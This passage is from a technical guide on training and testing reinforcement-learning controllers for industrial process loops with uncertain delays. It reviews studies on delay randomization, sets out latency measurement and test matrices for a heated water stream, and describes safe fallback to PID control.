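Late gains usually do less harm than late valve positions, because the PID controller still responds to the current error. The exception is a plant whose behaviour changes quickly. If Bloor and colleagues' reactor moved into its difficult region before the lower gain arrived, the concentration would begin to oscillate.

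A policy that sends setpoints to a PID loop has its own delay margin, because that loop is part of the plant it controls. Suppose the heated stream's PI controller has a gain of 2.5, and a policy adjusts the setpoint in proportion to the accumulated temperature error. If the outer loop has the same crossover frequency as the inner one, 0.025 radians per second, its phase margin is only about 31°, compared with 61° for the inner loop. The policy should therefore act more slowly than the inner loop, and it should be retested whenever someone retunes the PID controller.

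If the policy adjusts a controller's gains, an engineer can limit them in advance. Bloor and colleagues set lower and upper limits on every gain their network can choose. On the heated stream with 9 s of added delay, a PI controller with an integral time of 100 s is stable up to a gain of 5.4, and a phase margin of 60° requires a gain of no more than 1.8. An upper limit between these values keeps the loop stable whatever gain the policy selects, provided the gain changes slowly. The calculation assumes a constant gain, so a policy that switches between two safe gains every few seconds could still disturb the loop.

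## Training with randomized delays

A Smith predictor or a fixed-length action buffer suits a known delay. But often the engineer knows the delay only roughly, or it changes with water flow or network traffic. The policy can then train under many delays instead of one. In *delay-randomized training*, the simulator draws the delays, and sometimes the control interval, at random from ranges the engineer chooses.

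Training with randomized delays comes from robotics. Tran and Yücel, in *Safe and Efficient Control of a Brayton Cycle Heat Pump*, credit Tobin and colleagues (2017) with *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy learns to work across all the variations. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized the time between actions for a robot arm, and Tan and colleagues randomized the latency of a four-legged robot. Both groups also randomized physical properties such as mass and friction, and then ran their policies on real robots.

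### The procedure

1. Choose a range for the observation delay, the action delay and the control interval.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value from each range. Draw any variation from step to step separately.
3. Advance the process equations in short steps, such as half a second, and put each reading in a queue with its arrival time. At each decision, give the policy the newest reading that has arrived.
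4. Put each action in a second queue and move the valve when the action delay has passed. Until then, the valve stays where it is.
5. Repeat this over many episodes, with new draws each time, while the learning algorithm adjusts the policy as usual.
6. Stop training and run the finished policy at fixed delays and intervals across the ranges, including both ends, and then beyond them.

The last step uses fixed delays because an average over random delays can hide a failure at one end of the range. Any action buffer in the policy must cover the longest total delay. If the control interval varies, the reward and discount factor for each step must also change with the interval's length, using the correction from Tallec and colleagues.

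### Ranges for the heated stream

Most of the numbers come from the delay budget. A reading waits up to 1 s for the DCS scan and up to 5 s for the gateway's poll. Suppose the 1 s for network and calculation is split evenly before and after the policy's decision. The action may then wait up to another second for the DCS module to run. The 20 s in the pipe assumes a flow of 2 litres a second. If the flow can be a third higher or lower, the water takes between 15 and 30 s.

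| Quantity | Range in seconds | Range in 10 s steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observation delay | 0.5 to 6.5 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Action delay | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Dead time in the pipe | 15 to 30 | 1.5 to 3 |
| **Total delay** | **16 to 38** | **1.6 to 3.8** |
| Control interval | 10 to 12 | 1 to 1.2 |

The simulator needs internal steps shorter than the control step because rounding the latency of 1 to 8 s to whole control steps would make it either 0 or 10 s. The control interval is at least 10 s because a busy computer makes decisions late rather than early. With a total delay of up to 38 s, the next reading can depend on the action from four steps ago, so the action buffer must hold four actions.

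A change in flow affects the tank as well as the pipe. With a third less flow, the tank's lag grows from 100 to 150 s. The same steam heats less water, so the gain rises from 1 to 1.5. The simulator should therefore draw the flow at random and calculate the dead time, lag and gain from it. If it drew the three separately, the policy would also train on plants that can't exist, such as one with a long dead time and a short lag, and might become more cautious than necessary.

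For other quantities, Tran and Yücel matched the width of each range to the uncertainty. In their simulated heat pump, they varied the well-calibrated compressor and turbine characteristics by only 2% in each direction, but heat transfer and actuator delays by up to 40%.

### One draw per episode or one per step

A delay drawn once per episode represents a constant that the engineer doesn't know, such as the pipe's dead time on a particular day. A policy with memory can estimate this delay and adjust its later actions. For example, if the valve opens by 10 points and the reading starts to rise 35 s later, the total delay is about 35 s. The policy can't estimate the delay while the valve and temperature stay still. A policy without memory needs one response that works acceptably across the whole range of delays.

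Tran and Yücel randomized their actuators' response time once per episode. Their policy made a decision every 30 s from current measurements and actuator positions, and received no history. They tested two policies, one that controlled the heat pump alone and one that worked alongside PI controllers, on 50 new variations of the simulator. Both kept following the temperature setpoint. But all 50 variations came from the training ranges, and several properties changed at once, so the test doesn't show how much actuator delay either policy tolerates. The researchers had validated the simulator against measurements from a prototype in Cottbus but had not yet tried the policies on that prototype.

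Drawing a new delay at every step simulates jitter, but it prepares a policy poorly for a constant, unknown delay. For example, if the policy on the heated stream decides every 5 s and each reading is delayed by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 s with equal probability, newer readings often arrive before older ones. The newest reading available is therefore only 7.6 s old on average, and it is 20 s old at fewer than 4% of decisions. A PI-like policy with a gain of 4 tolerates about 19 s of added delay on this plant. Such a policy would be stable in training but unstable on a plant where every reading is 20 s old.

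Drawing each message's delay independently doesn't model network traffic well. Slow messages came in clusters in the WiFi recordings of Wikman and colleagues, so replaying a log of the plant's own connection in the simulator is more realistic. If the DCS and the policy's computer hold each message until all have the same delay, the jitter disappears and the simulator only needs to randomize the constant delays.

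### Phosphorus removal at Kolding

Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024), in *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays*, compared training with random delays, constant delays and no delays, using data from a working plant that treats wastewater from Kolding, Denmark. The plant removes phosphorus partly by adding an iron salt before biological treatment and an aluminium salt after it. Adding too little of either salt leaves phosphorus in the water, and the plant pays tax on it, while adding too much wastes money on chemicals.

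The researchers had two years of plant data. The published dataset (Mohammadi, 2024, *Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System*) has a two-minute sampling interval. As a simulator, the researchers used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the plant data to predict the plant's next state from its current state and the two chemical doses. The policy's reward was the negative of the total cost, multiplied by a penalty that grew steeply as the phosphorus concentration rose above its target.

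Three policies were trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. The first had no added delay. The second had constant observation and action delays, each set to the longest value in its range. For the third, the simulator drew both delays uniformly at random from their ranges at every step. Training used 16 parallel copies of the simulator, some with random starting points or episode lengths. The policies trained with delays outperformed the one trained without them only after about 10 million steps, which would be 38 years of plant time at two minutes a step.

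The table compares the best policy of each kind with the plant's existing PID control. Costs are in Danish kroner.

| Controller | Deviation from target | Average phosphorus (mg/l) | Chemicals | Tax | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing PID | 24.17% | 0.98 | 503 | 2,421 | 2,925 |
| Trained without delay | 19.17% | 0.85 | 2,850 | 2,127 | 4,977 |
| Trained with constant delay | 9.81% | 0.69 | 2,091 | 1,781 | 3,871 |
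| Trained with random delay | 5.59% | 0.62 | 1,074 | 1,579 | 2,653 |

The random-delay policy stayed closest to the target and cost 9% less than PID. No other learned policy cost less than PID. The paper also says the learned policies used less of the chemicals, but its figures contradict this. Chemicals cost about twice as much under the random-delay policy as under PID, though the tax savings were larger than the extra chemical cost.

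### Why the random-delay policy may have won

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that training with random delays makes a policy better at handling the changing delays of a real plant. However, the two policies trained with delays also received an action buffer and the current values of both delays, which the policy trained without delay did not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of random delays from that of the extra inputs.

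The policy without delay fell behind the other two after about 10 million steps, which suggests that the inputs mattered. With the same information, it should be able to achieve at least as much reward as a delayed policy, because it could always wait before acting on the plant's state. Either its training went badly, or the other two had useful information that it lacked.

The second explanation is plausible because the simulator was trained on real measurements, in which phosphorus responds to a dose only after some time. An LSTM can reproduce this lag even when the researchers add no delay. An action buffer would then help by recording doses that have not yet taken effect, whether or not the training delays are random.

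The random-delay and constant-delay policies are easier to compare, since both had the buffer and the delay values. But the constant delays were set to the maximum, so they were longer on average than the random ones, and the random-delay policy may have had an easier task. Lee and colleagues found on simulated robots that performance falls as a constant delay grows, even when the policy has a matching action buffer.

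The study gives neither numerical ranges for the delays nor the delays used during evaluation. Dividing each controller's total reward by its average reward per step gives 720 steps for PID and the policy without delay, but about 734 for the other two policies. The extra steps may have filled the delay queues at the start, which would mean that only those two policies ran with delays. If so, the four controllers weren't tested under the same conditions. The evaluation was also short, since 720 steps at two minutes each is only one day of operation.

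The comparison with PID is weaker still. The researchers had no access to the plant's controller, so they replayed its past doses. These couldn't change when the simulated phosphorus concentration departed from the historical one, as a real PID controller's doses would have. The result therefore doesn't show that the learned policies would beat a working PID controller, retuned or not.

All the controllers ran in the learned simulator, which has its own errors. Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning based simulators for the phosphorus removal process control*, found that their models were over 97% accurate one step ahead but less accurate over longer periods, because each error carried over into the next prediction. The delay study used an improved version of the simulator. No trial of the policies on the Kolding plant appears to have been published.

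A more informative experiment would compare four kinds of policy, trained with and without an action buffer and with and without random delays. It would use several random seeds for each kind and test all the policies under the same delays. Until someone does this, the Kolding study is better evidence for giving a policy information about delayed actions than for randomizing the delays.

### One controller for many plants

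McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, randomized the plant's gain and lag as well as its dead time. Their recurrent policy adjusts the two settings of a PI controller, which moves the valve. Each training episode used a new simulated plant with one lag and one dead time, like the heated stream. The gain ranged from 0.25 to 1, the lag from 0.25 to 1 time unit, and the dead time from zero to the length of the lag. All three stayed constant within an episode, so the policy could infer them from the plant's response.

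The setpoint changed every 11 time units, and the policy adjusted the PI settings four times between changes. The policy received the current settings, the error and the accumulated error, but not the plant's gain, lag or dead time. A second network, used only in training to estimate future costs, did receive them. This is possible because the simulator sets these values and only the policy runs on the plant. Withholding them from the second network raised the policy's worst mean squared error from 0.030 to 0.467.

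The trained policy controlled plants across the whole range without further training. On the plant where it did best, its PI settings were within about 3% of those from Skogestad's SIMC rule, which requires a plant model. The settings came close to their final values after one setpoint change on the quickest plants and after 13 on the slowest, where they were already reasonable after the first change.

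The evidence on dead time is more limited. The researchers found that two combinations of the 100 numbers in the network's memory captured 98% of the variation between plants and corresponded to the gain and the lag. They held the ratio of dead time to lag nearly constant in that analysis, so it can't show whether the network also recognizes dead time separately. When the lag rose from 0.4 to 1 during operation, adapting the settings reduced the mean squared error from 0.0673 to 0.006, or about elevenfold, although the researchers describe the improvement as a hundredfold. They also tested a doubling of the gain during operation, but did not report a test in which only the dead time changed.

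McClement and colleagues also tried the policy on a simulation of the two-tank rig that Lawrence and colleagues had used. The rig has a dead time of about 13 s and a lag of 55 s, and it is nonlinear, unlike the training plants. To make it resemble a plant from the training range, they rescaled the measurements, actions and time using a deliberately rough model with a lag of 30 s and no dead time. The PI settings nearly converged in about four minutes. Random noise of 1 cm in the level made little difference, although the policy had trained without noise.

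The same rescaling would suit the heated stream with its thermometer, where the total dead time of 29 s is 29% of the lag. With the 60 s analyser, the dead time would exceed the lag, and the plant would fall outside the training range. McClement and colleagues suggest widening the range for such plants. They also say the method's stability needs more study and training should include noise and disturbances.

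### Delays from a different distribution

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which policies faced delays distributed differently from those in training. The paper's method, DA-Dreamer, learns a model of the task and uses it to estimate the current state. When a late reading arrives, the method goes back to the time of measurement, inserts the reading and recalculates the estimate from there. It uses the model's predictions where readings are still missing.

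DA-Dreamer and three other methods were trained on six simulated robot tasks with observation delays of 0 to 20 steps, all equally likely. The policies were then tested with delays of 0 to 10 steps, 10 to 20 steps, and a narrow spread around 10. DA-Dreamer scored much higher with the shorter delays and lost little with the longer ones. Two of the other methods hardly benefited from the fresher readings that shorter delays provided, and one of these also deteriorated sharply with delays of 10 to 20 steps.

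All three test distributions lie inside the training range. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can cope when some delays become more common than in training, but it doesn't test delays outside that range, such as 25 steps. One of the competing methods can't run with a 25-step delay because its input holds a fixed number of past actions.

Unlike the Kolding study, an additional experiment by Karamzade and colleagues separates the effect of training under delay from that of estimating the current state. They trained DA-Dreamer without delay, then ran it with delays of 0 to 10 steps, using the same method of estimating the state. Higher scores are better, including for the reaching arm, whose scores are negative.

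| Simulated task | Trained with delay | Trained without delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running robot | 4,985 | 2,642 |
| Hopping robot | 2,251 | 1,692 |
| Walking humanoid | 1,854 | 1,809 |
| Humanoid standing up | 220,017 | 267,659 |
| Reaching arm | −6.4 | −6.1 |
| Swimming robot | 347 | 350 |

Training with delay made a large difference on the running robot but little on most of the others. The hopping robot's score without delay training varied too much for a firm conclusion. The researchers suspect that longer training would have closed the gap on the standing-up task. On these tasks, a good estimate of the current state provided much of the benefit, and training with random delays sometimes added to it.

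Training with random delays was also not enough without such an estimate. In four simulated robot-arm tasks with delays of about 20 steps, a policy that treated the latest reading as current succeeded in 36% of episodes on average, compared with 84% for DA-Dreamer. With delays of 0 to 5 steps, the simpler policy succeeded in 92%. Randomization with ordinary inputs may therefore be enough for short delays, but long delays also call for an action buffer, a memory or a predictor.

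### The price of a wide range

A policy that can't tell which delay it faces must react gently enough for the longest one in its training range, so choosing a very wide range to cover uncertainty about the delay makes the policy less aggressive. For example, a PI controller on the heated stream with a total delay of 29 s, including the average wait between decisions, can have a gain of 1.8 and still keep a phase margin of 60°. At the top of the range in the table above, the total is 43 s with the same wait, and the gain has to fall to 1.2. Adding the analyser's 90 s would lower it to 0.39.

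The accumulated error after a lasting disturbance is inversely proportional to this gain. It would be about 1.5 times as large with the chosen range and 4.6 times as large with the analyser included, even on days when the delay was only 29 s. A separate policy for the analyser would avoid most of that increase.

A policy that receives or can infer the delay can be less cautious. Its inputs can include the age of each reading, calculated from timestamps, and the pipe's dead time, calculated from a flow measurement. DA-Dreamer's higher scores with shorter delays show that a policy trained on a wide range of delays can still benefit from fresh readings. McClement and colleagues' network appears to start with small moves suited to a high plant gain, then adapt as it receives more data from the plant.

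Even a policy with memory can handle only a limited range of plants in practice. McClement and colleagues point out that if some plants in the range are much faster than others, no single interval between the policy's decisions suits them all. A long interval misses a fast plant's whole response, while a short one spreads a slow plant's response over so many steps that a recurrent network has difficulty relating them.

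### Delays outside the range

A policy trained with randomized delays may not handle delays outside the training range. Good performance at 38 s, for example, does not guarantee good performance at 45 s. Extending the range raises this limit but does not remove it, and a policy that can't identify the delay must then act more cautiously.

In practice, engineers should treat the training range as an operating limit. The DCS can measure the latency from timestamps and estimate the pipe's delay from the flow. If the total exceeds 38 s, the DCS can return control of the valve to a gently tuned PID controller. The PID controller also has a delay margin, but an engineer can calculate it in advance. The training range should extend somewhat beyond the switchover limit, because the delay measurements have errors and switching takes time.

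### The right delays on the wrong plant

A policy that passes every simulated test in the delay range can still fail on the real process if the simulator is wrong about something other than delay. For example, a policy that acts like the PI controller with a gain of 2.5, which tolerates 42.8 s of added delay on the heated stream, would pass a simulated test with 30 s of added delay. But if the real steam valve has twice the effect of the simulated one, the loop behaves as if the controller had a gain of 5. The delay margin then falls to 11.4 s, and an added delay of 12 s would make the temperature oscillate.

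Randomizing the gain and lag along with the delays protects against this kind of error, provided the true values lie inside the ranges. McClement and colleagues vary all three, and Tran and Yücel vary heat transfer and machine characteristics as well. But randomizing parameters can't add an effect that the simulator's equations leave out. If the simulator contains no valve friction, the policy never trains with a sticking valve, however much the delays vary. A simulator learned from data can have a similar gap if the plant's operators never tried some of the actions that the policy later takes.

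A step test on the plant can reveal some of these errors. The engineer moves the valve, records the reading through the same DCS and gateway that the policy will use, and repeats the move in the simulator with many draws from the ranges. If the real response starts earlier or later than all the simulated ones, the delay range is wrong. If it starts at the right time but rises too fast or settles at the wrong level, the error is in the simulated process, and a wider delay range won't correct it.

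## Testing timing before commissioning

A step test compares the simulated process with the real one, but it samples the latency only once or twice. Before the policy controls the valve, an engineer can measure how the latency varies, reproduce that variation in a test away from the plant, and lengthen the delays there until the loop fails.

### Timing the real loop

The engineer first records a timestamp at every stage. One reading on the heated stream might produce this log:

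| Event | Time since the DCS read the thermometer |
|---|---:|
| Gateway polls the reading | 3.2 s |
| Policy starts its calculation | 3.6 s |
| Action reaches the DCS | 4.1 s |
| DCS module writes the valve position | 5.0 s |

Here the wait for the gateway's poll accounts for most of the 5 s.

Timestamps from different computers are comparable only if their clocks agree. *A One-way Delay Metric for IPPM* (Almes, 1999), an internet standard, gives the example of a clock that drifts by 1.3 ms an hour, or nearly a second a month. It is simpler to time the round trip on one clock, as Wikman and colleagues do. The DCS writes its current time into a spare variable, and the policy returns that number with its action.

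This method also avoids mistaking a steady value for a delayed one. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, a page of the OPC UA standard, a value's *source timestamp* should give the time of its last change. If the temperature has been steady for three minutes, its source timestamp is three minutes old even if the connection adds no delay. The DCS clock avoids this problem because it changes at every scan.

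Average latency is not enough to test a controller's timing before commissioning. *A One-Way Delay Metric for IPPM* (Almes, 2016), the current version of the internet standard, also defines percentiles, the median and the minimum. A message that never arrives has no measurable delay, so lost packets need to be reported separately, according to an IETF memo on packet loss. The longest run of consecutive losses also matters for a policy.

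Suppose a week's log for the heated stream has a median latency of 4.5 s and a maximum of 10 s, which is 2 s more than the delay budget allowed. The gateway sometimes lost a message but never two in a row. With a decision every 10 s, the week contains 60,480 decisions. If delays above 10 s occurred independently, a week without one would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 2.3 days. Long delays tend to cluster, so the evidence is weaker than that. The log should therefore cover start-ups, backups and other busy periods, and the tests should include delays longer than any in the log.

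### A copy of the loop

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, recommends testing a system first on separate infrastructure, then in more realistic tests, and only then in the plant. The more realistic tests include *hardware in the loop*, in which real control equipment runs a simulated process.

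*Key Performance Indicators for Process Control System Cybersecurity Performance Analysis* (Tang, 2017) describes a suitable test rig at NIST. A computer simulates the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 41 sensors and 12 actuators. The simulated measurements pass through a real programmable logic controller and an OPC server to a control program on another computer, and the control actions return the same way. The server polls the logic controller ten times a second. All the computers synchronize their clocks with one time server and record their network traffic. NIST built the rig to measure how security products affect control, but a learned policy could replace the control program.

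Tang points out that a moderate network delay may not affect how a slow chemical process performs until delays accumulate in the underlying systems. The engineer should therefore record latency and temperature separately, because the temperature can remain well controlled while the connection gets slower.

A rig with the real gateway reproduces its polling and queues, so nobody has to model them. But the rig runs in real time, and its network may carry less traffic than the plant's. A practical approach is to run the full set of tests in the simulator, using delays from the plant's log, and repeat the most important ones on the rig.

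### Three sweeps and their combination

Studies of delayed reinforcement learning often use different test protocols, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* observes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, provide an open-source library with exact definitions of three timing faults:

- **Observation delay.** The library stores past observations with their times. For a delay of 3 s, it returns the value from 3 s ago, interpolating between the stored values on either side. This avoids rounding the delay to a whole control step.
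- **Action delay.** A queue holds recent actions and executes the one from a chosen number of steps earlier. The first action of the episode fills the queue at the start.
- **Variable hold time.** Each interval is the normal one plus a random extension from an exponential distribution, which produces many short extensions and a few long ones. The average extension changes between episodes. The simulator holds the action for the nearest whole number of its internal steps.

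For the heated stream, the normal interval is 10 s. If intervals run an average of 0.5 s longer, about 98% of them last between 10 and 12 s.

These definitions need some changes for a process plant. Interpolation suits a thermometer but not an analyser, because it creates values the analyser never reported and smooths out the jump between results. The simulator should instead deliver the newest result that has arrived. The action queue should count the simulator's half-second steps instead of control steps. The engineer also has to add lost messages, which none of the three definitions covers. When a message is lost, the policy keeps its last reading or the valve keeps its last position.

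The first sweep adds a constant delay and increases it until the loop fails. The second changes the control interval. The third replays the logged latencies, then applies wider random variation and drops several messages in a row. A policy may pass the first sweep and fail the third. *CALF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning over networks, notes that methods such as action buffers work for small, fixed delays but fail when delays vary or messages are lost. On the heated stream, if readings stopped when the temperature was 4 points too low, the PI-like policy would keep opening the valve one more point every 10 s.

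The last test combines the faults. All tests should use the same disturbances and random seeds, so that any difference in results comes from the timing.

### Timing results from robots

Chen, Hu and colleagues report timing results only for tasks outside process control. A simulated one-legged robot, which chooses an action every 8 ms, lost about two-thirds of its score when its actions arrived one or two steps late, because a late action makes it fall. Combining this delay with changes in friction, mass, motor strength and other conditions reduced performance more than any one of them alone.

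In a separate test of timing faults on the same robot, the method that coped best with late actions randomly varied gravity, body shape and motor strength during training, but not delay. This fits the earlier finding that how strongly a policy reacts largely determines how much delay it tolerates. The test included no policy trained with random delays, so it does not show that such training is unnecessary.

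High scores also did not guarantee safety. On a simulated humanoid robot, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for the full 20 s in only about a quarter of episodes with action delays of 20 to 80 ms.

These figures don't apply to the heated stream, which settles by itself, but part of the test design does. The researchers took a two-armed robot's execution delay of 83 ms from hardware logs, then tested shorter and longer delays.

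### A test matrix for the heated stream

The matrix below applies the same principle to the heated stream. Its middle column lists the worst values from the week's log, or from the expected range for the control interval.

| Test | Milder | Worst expected | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added delay | 0 and 5 s | 10 s | 20, 30 and 40 s |
| Control interval | 10 s | 12 s | 1, 20 and 60 s |
| Random latency | replay of the log | 0 to 10 s | 0 to 20 s |
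| Lost messages in a row | none | 1 | 2 and 4 |
| All combined | 5 s delay, 10 s interval | 10 s delay, 12 s interval, 1 lost | 20 s delay, 20 s interval, 2 lost |

Testing at the 1 s interval shows what happens if someone removes the fixed-rate wrapper. The PI-like policy is unstable at that interval, so the DCS must prevent this change. Each test should use both a small and a large disturbance, since a neural network may tolerate less delay for one than the other.

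The constant-delay row can be calculated for the PI-like policy with a gain of 2.5 and a decision every 10 s. Suppose the incoming water cools enough to lower the reading by 10 percentage points if the valve stayed still. The valve must eventually open by 10 points, so it travels at least that far. The damping column compares the valve's second overshoot past its final position with its first.

| Added delay | Second overshoot / first | Peak error | Valve travel in 30 minutes |
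|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 2% | 3.2 points | 14 points |
| 5 s | 7% | 3.4 points | 17 points |
| 10 s | 16% | 3.8 points | 23 points |
| 20 s | 41% | 4.3 points | 46 points |
| 30 s | 76% | 4.8 points | 135 points |
| 40 s | 123% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The peak error rises slowly, but valve travel increases almost sixfold between 10 and 30 s, so an engineer who looked only at peak error would miss most of the deterioration.

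The pass criteria might be:

- **Damping:** at the worst measured delay, each overshoot is at most a quarter of the previous one in the same direction.
- **Peak error:** at that delay, the temperature strays at most 4 points from the setpoint.
- **Valve travel:** at that delay, the valve travels at most 25 points in 30 minutes.
- **Reserve:** the first delay at which the oscillation no longer dies away is at least twice the worst measured delay.

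These limits are illustrative and don't come from a standard. On a real plant, the acceptable peak depends on the product and equipment, and the acceptable travel depends on valve wear.

The policy passes all four. Its oscillation stops dying away at a delay of about 36 s, which is 26 s above the longest measured delay of 10 s. With a gain of 5, the limit would be about 6 s. That policy would be stable at the median latency of 4.5 s but not at the longest, so it would have passed a test that used only the median.

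The result also depends on the water flow. With a third less flow, the pipe's dead time is 30 s, the tank's lag is 150 s and the gain is 1.5. With 10 s of added delay at this flow, the second overshoot is about half the first, and the limit drops from 36 to about 19 s. The policy therefore fails the damping test and narrowly misses the required reserve. The engineer can retrain it to react more gently, or let it run only above a minimum flow. Because of this dependence on flow, every row of the matrix needs testing at the lowest, normal and highest flows.

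### The limits of shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the policy receives live readings and calculates actions, but the existing controller still moves the valve. The DCS only logs the policy's calculated actions.

Shadow mode is a good test of the connection because it shows how old the readings are, how often they repeat, and whether the policy's computer keeps up during busy periods. Engineers can also time the return path by having the policy write its action to an unused variable in the same DCS module that would move the valve.

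Shadow mode cannot reveal a feedback oscillation, because the policy's actions never affect the temperature. Suppose the existing PID controller keeps the temperature within 0.2 points of the setpoint, and the policy in shadow mode acts like a PI controller with a gain of 10. This policy is unstable on the heated stream even without added latency, and once connected it would make each swing larger than the last. In shadow mode, however, its proportional term proposes moves of at most 2 points, which look harmless. Extending the test from a day to a month would not make the instability any easier to detect.

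In shadow mode, the policy's action buffer should still contain the real valve positions, not the policy's own proposals.

Shadow data can still help estimate stability. The engineer can measure how strongly the policy's proposals change with the temperature, then combine this with a plant model to calculate a delay margin. The result depends on the model, and the engineer can observe the real closed loop only once the policy moves the valve. The first live trial should start with small setpoint changes, tight limits on valve movement and an operator ready to take over.

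### Detecting stale readings and a stopped policy

In service, the policy should not act on readings older than a set limit. A limit of 15 s would suit the heated stream. It allows for one lost message, and adding 1.5 s for the action still keeps the total below the 19 s at which the low-flow loop fails.

According to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*, an OPC UA client can request a value no older than a chosen maximum, but a server that can't provide one returns its "best effort" value instead of rejecting the request. The policy's computer must therefore check the value's age itself. The OPC Foundation also requires clients to check at least whether a value's status is good, uncertain or bad before using it.

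An age check based on the source timestamp would reject an unchanging temperature. The *server timestamp*, which records when the server received a value or knew it to be accurate, avoids this problem. But if readings pass through two servers, each applies its own server timestamp, so the second timestamp can be recent even when the first server's data is old. For an analyser, the safest signal is a counter that increases with every new result, even when two results are identical.

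The DCS also needs a *heartbeat*, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the policy is still working. The OPC Foundation's *6.2.9.6 MessageReceiveTimeout* defines a time limit for OPC UA messages, after which the receiver enters an error state. Heartbeat and keep-alive messages reset the timer. The timeout detects a broken connection, but a policy program could freeze while its communication software keeps sending heartbeats. The policy should therefore increase a counter after each completed calculation. If the counter on the heated stream hasn't changed for 25 s, the policy has missed at least one decision and probably two, and the DCS should take over.

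Such a warning has to last long enough for the DCS to register it. In McMillan's column, Morgan notes that a slow module picks up a status that persists, but scan rate becomes a concern when the status is only momentary.

### Returning control to the PID loop

CISA recommends thresholds for returning to conventional control and failsafe mechanisms that restore either ordinary automation or manual operation. *PID Function Block*, a page from an equipment manual, describes what happens when an outside computer fails to write within a set time. If the computer was supplying a setpoint, the block switches to automatic and the PID controller keeps working. If it was supplying the valve position, as a direct policy does, the block switches to manual.

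A supervisory policy therefore fails safely on such a system, but after a direct policy fails, nothing corrects the temperature until an operator intervenes. The engineer has to add logic that switches the PID controller from manual to automatic when the direct policy fails. That controller should take its temperature reading within the DCS, so it still works when the gateway fails. If the thermometer fails, PID control won't work either, and the valve should move to a position the operators have chosen in advance.

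The change of controller should be *bumpless*, which means the valve doesn't jump. To achieve this, the DCS sets the integral part of the PID controller's output to

integral part = current valve position − Kc · e

Suppose the valve is at 48%, the temperature is 2 points too low and the PID gain is 1.2. The integral term must start at 48 − 2.4 = 45.6%. If it were still at an old value of 40%, the valve would jump from 48% to 42.4%, closing when it should be opening.

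If the policy was already oscillating, the last valve position may be at one end of a swing. Moving the valve gradually to its average position over the last full cycle then gives a better starting point. The policy shouldn't resume automatically when the connection recovers, because an intermittent fault would then switch control back and forth. The engineer can test this on the rig by unplugging the gateway during a disturbance.

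### When to repeat the tests

A policy's test results apply only to the timing under which it passed. Changes in the control system can alter that timing even if the policy stays the same.

| Change | Repeat |
|---|---|
| DCS scan interval | Latency log, delay and interval sweeps |
| Analyser or its cycle time | All sweeps, with a new age limit |
| Gateway, firewall or network settings | Latency log, delay and jitter sweeps |
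| PID tuning under a supervisory policy | Delay sweep and combined test |
| Valve, pipe or normal flow range | Step test, then all sweeps |

Gateway settings are easy to overlook. Ekrad, Johansson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Traffic-Aware Configuration of OPC UA PubSub in Industrial Automation Networks* that OPC UA's publish-subscribe mode lacks clear guidelines for matching its settings to different kinds of industrial traffic, and that a poor match can compromise real-time requirements.

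These repeats can follow the method used on the NIST rig, where researchers measure the system's performance before adding any security product, then repeat the same measurements with the product installed. An engineer can use the latency log and test results from commissioning as the baseline. If a new firewall raises the longest latency on the heated stream from 10 to 14 s, the policy still has a reserve of 22 s at normal flow, but the valve travels about 29 points in 30 minutes, above the limit of 25. A faster connection also needs a check if the policy relies on a Smith predictor or a fixed action buffer, since both are set for the old delay.
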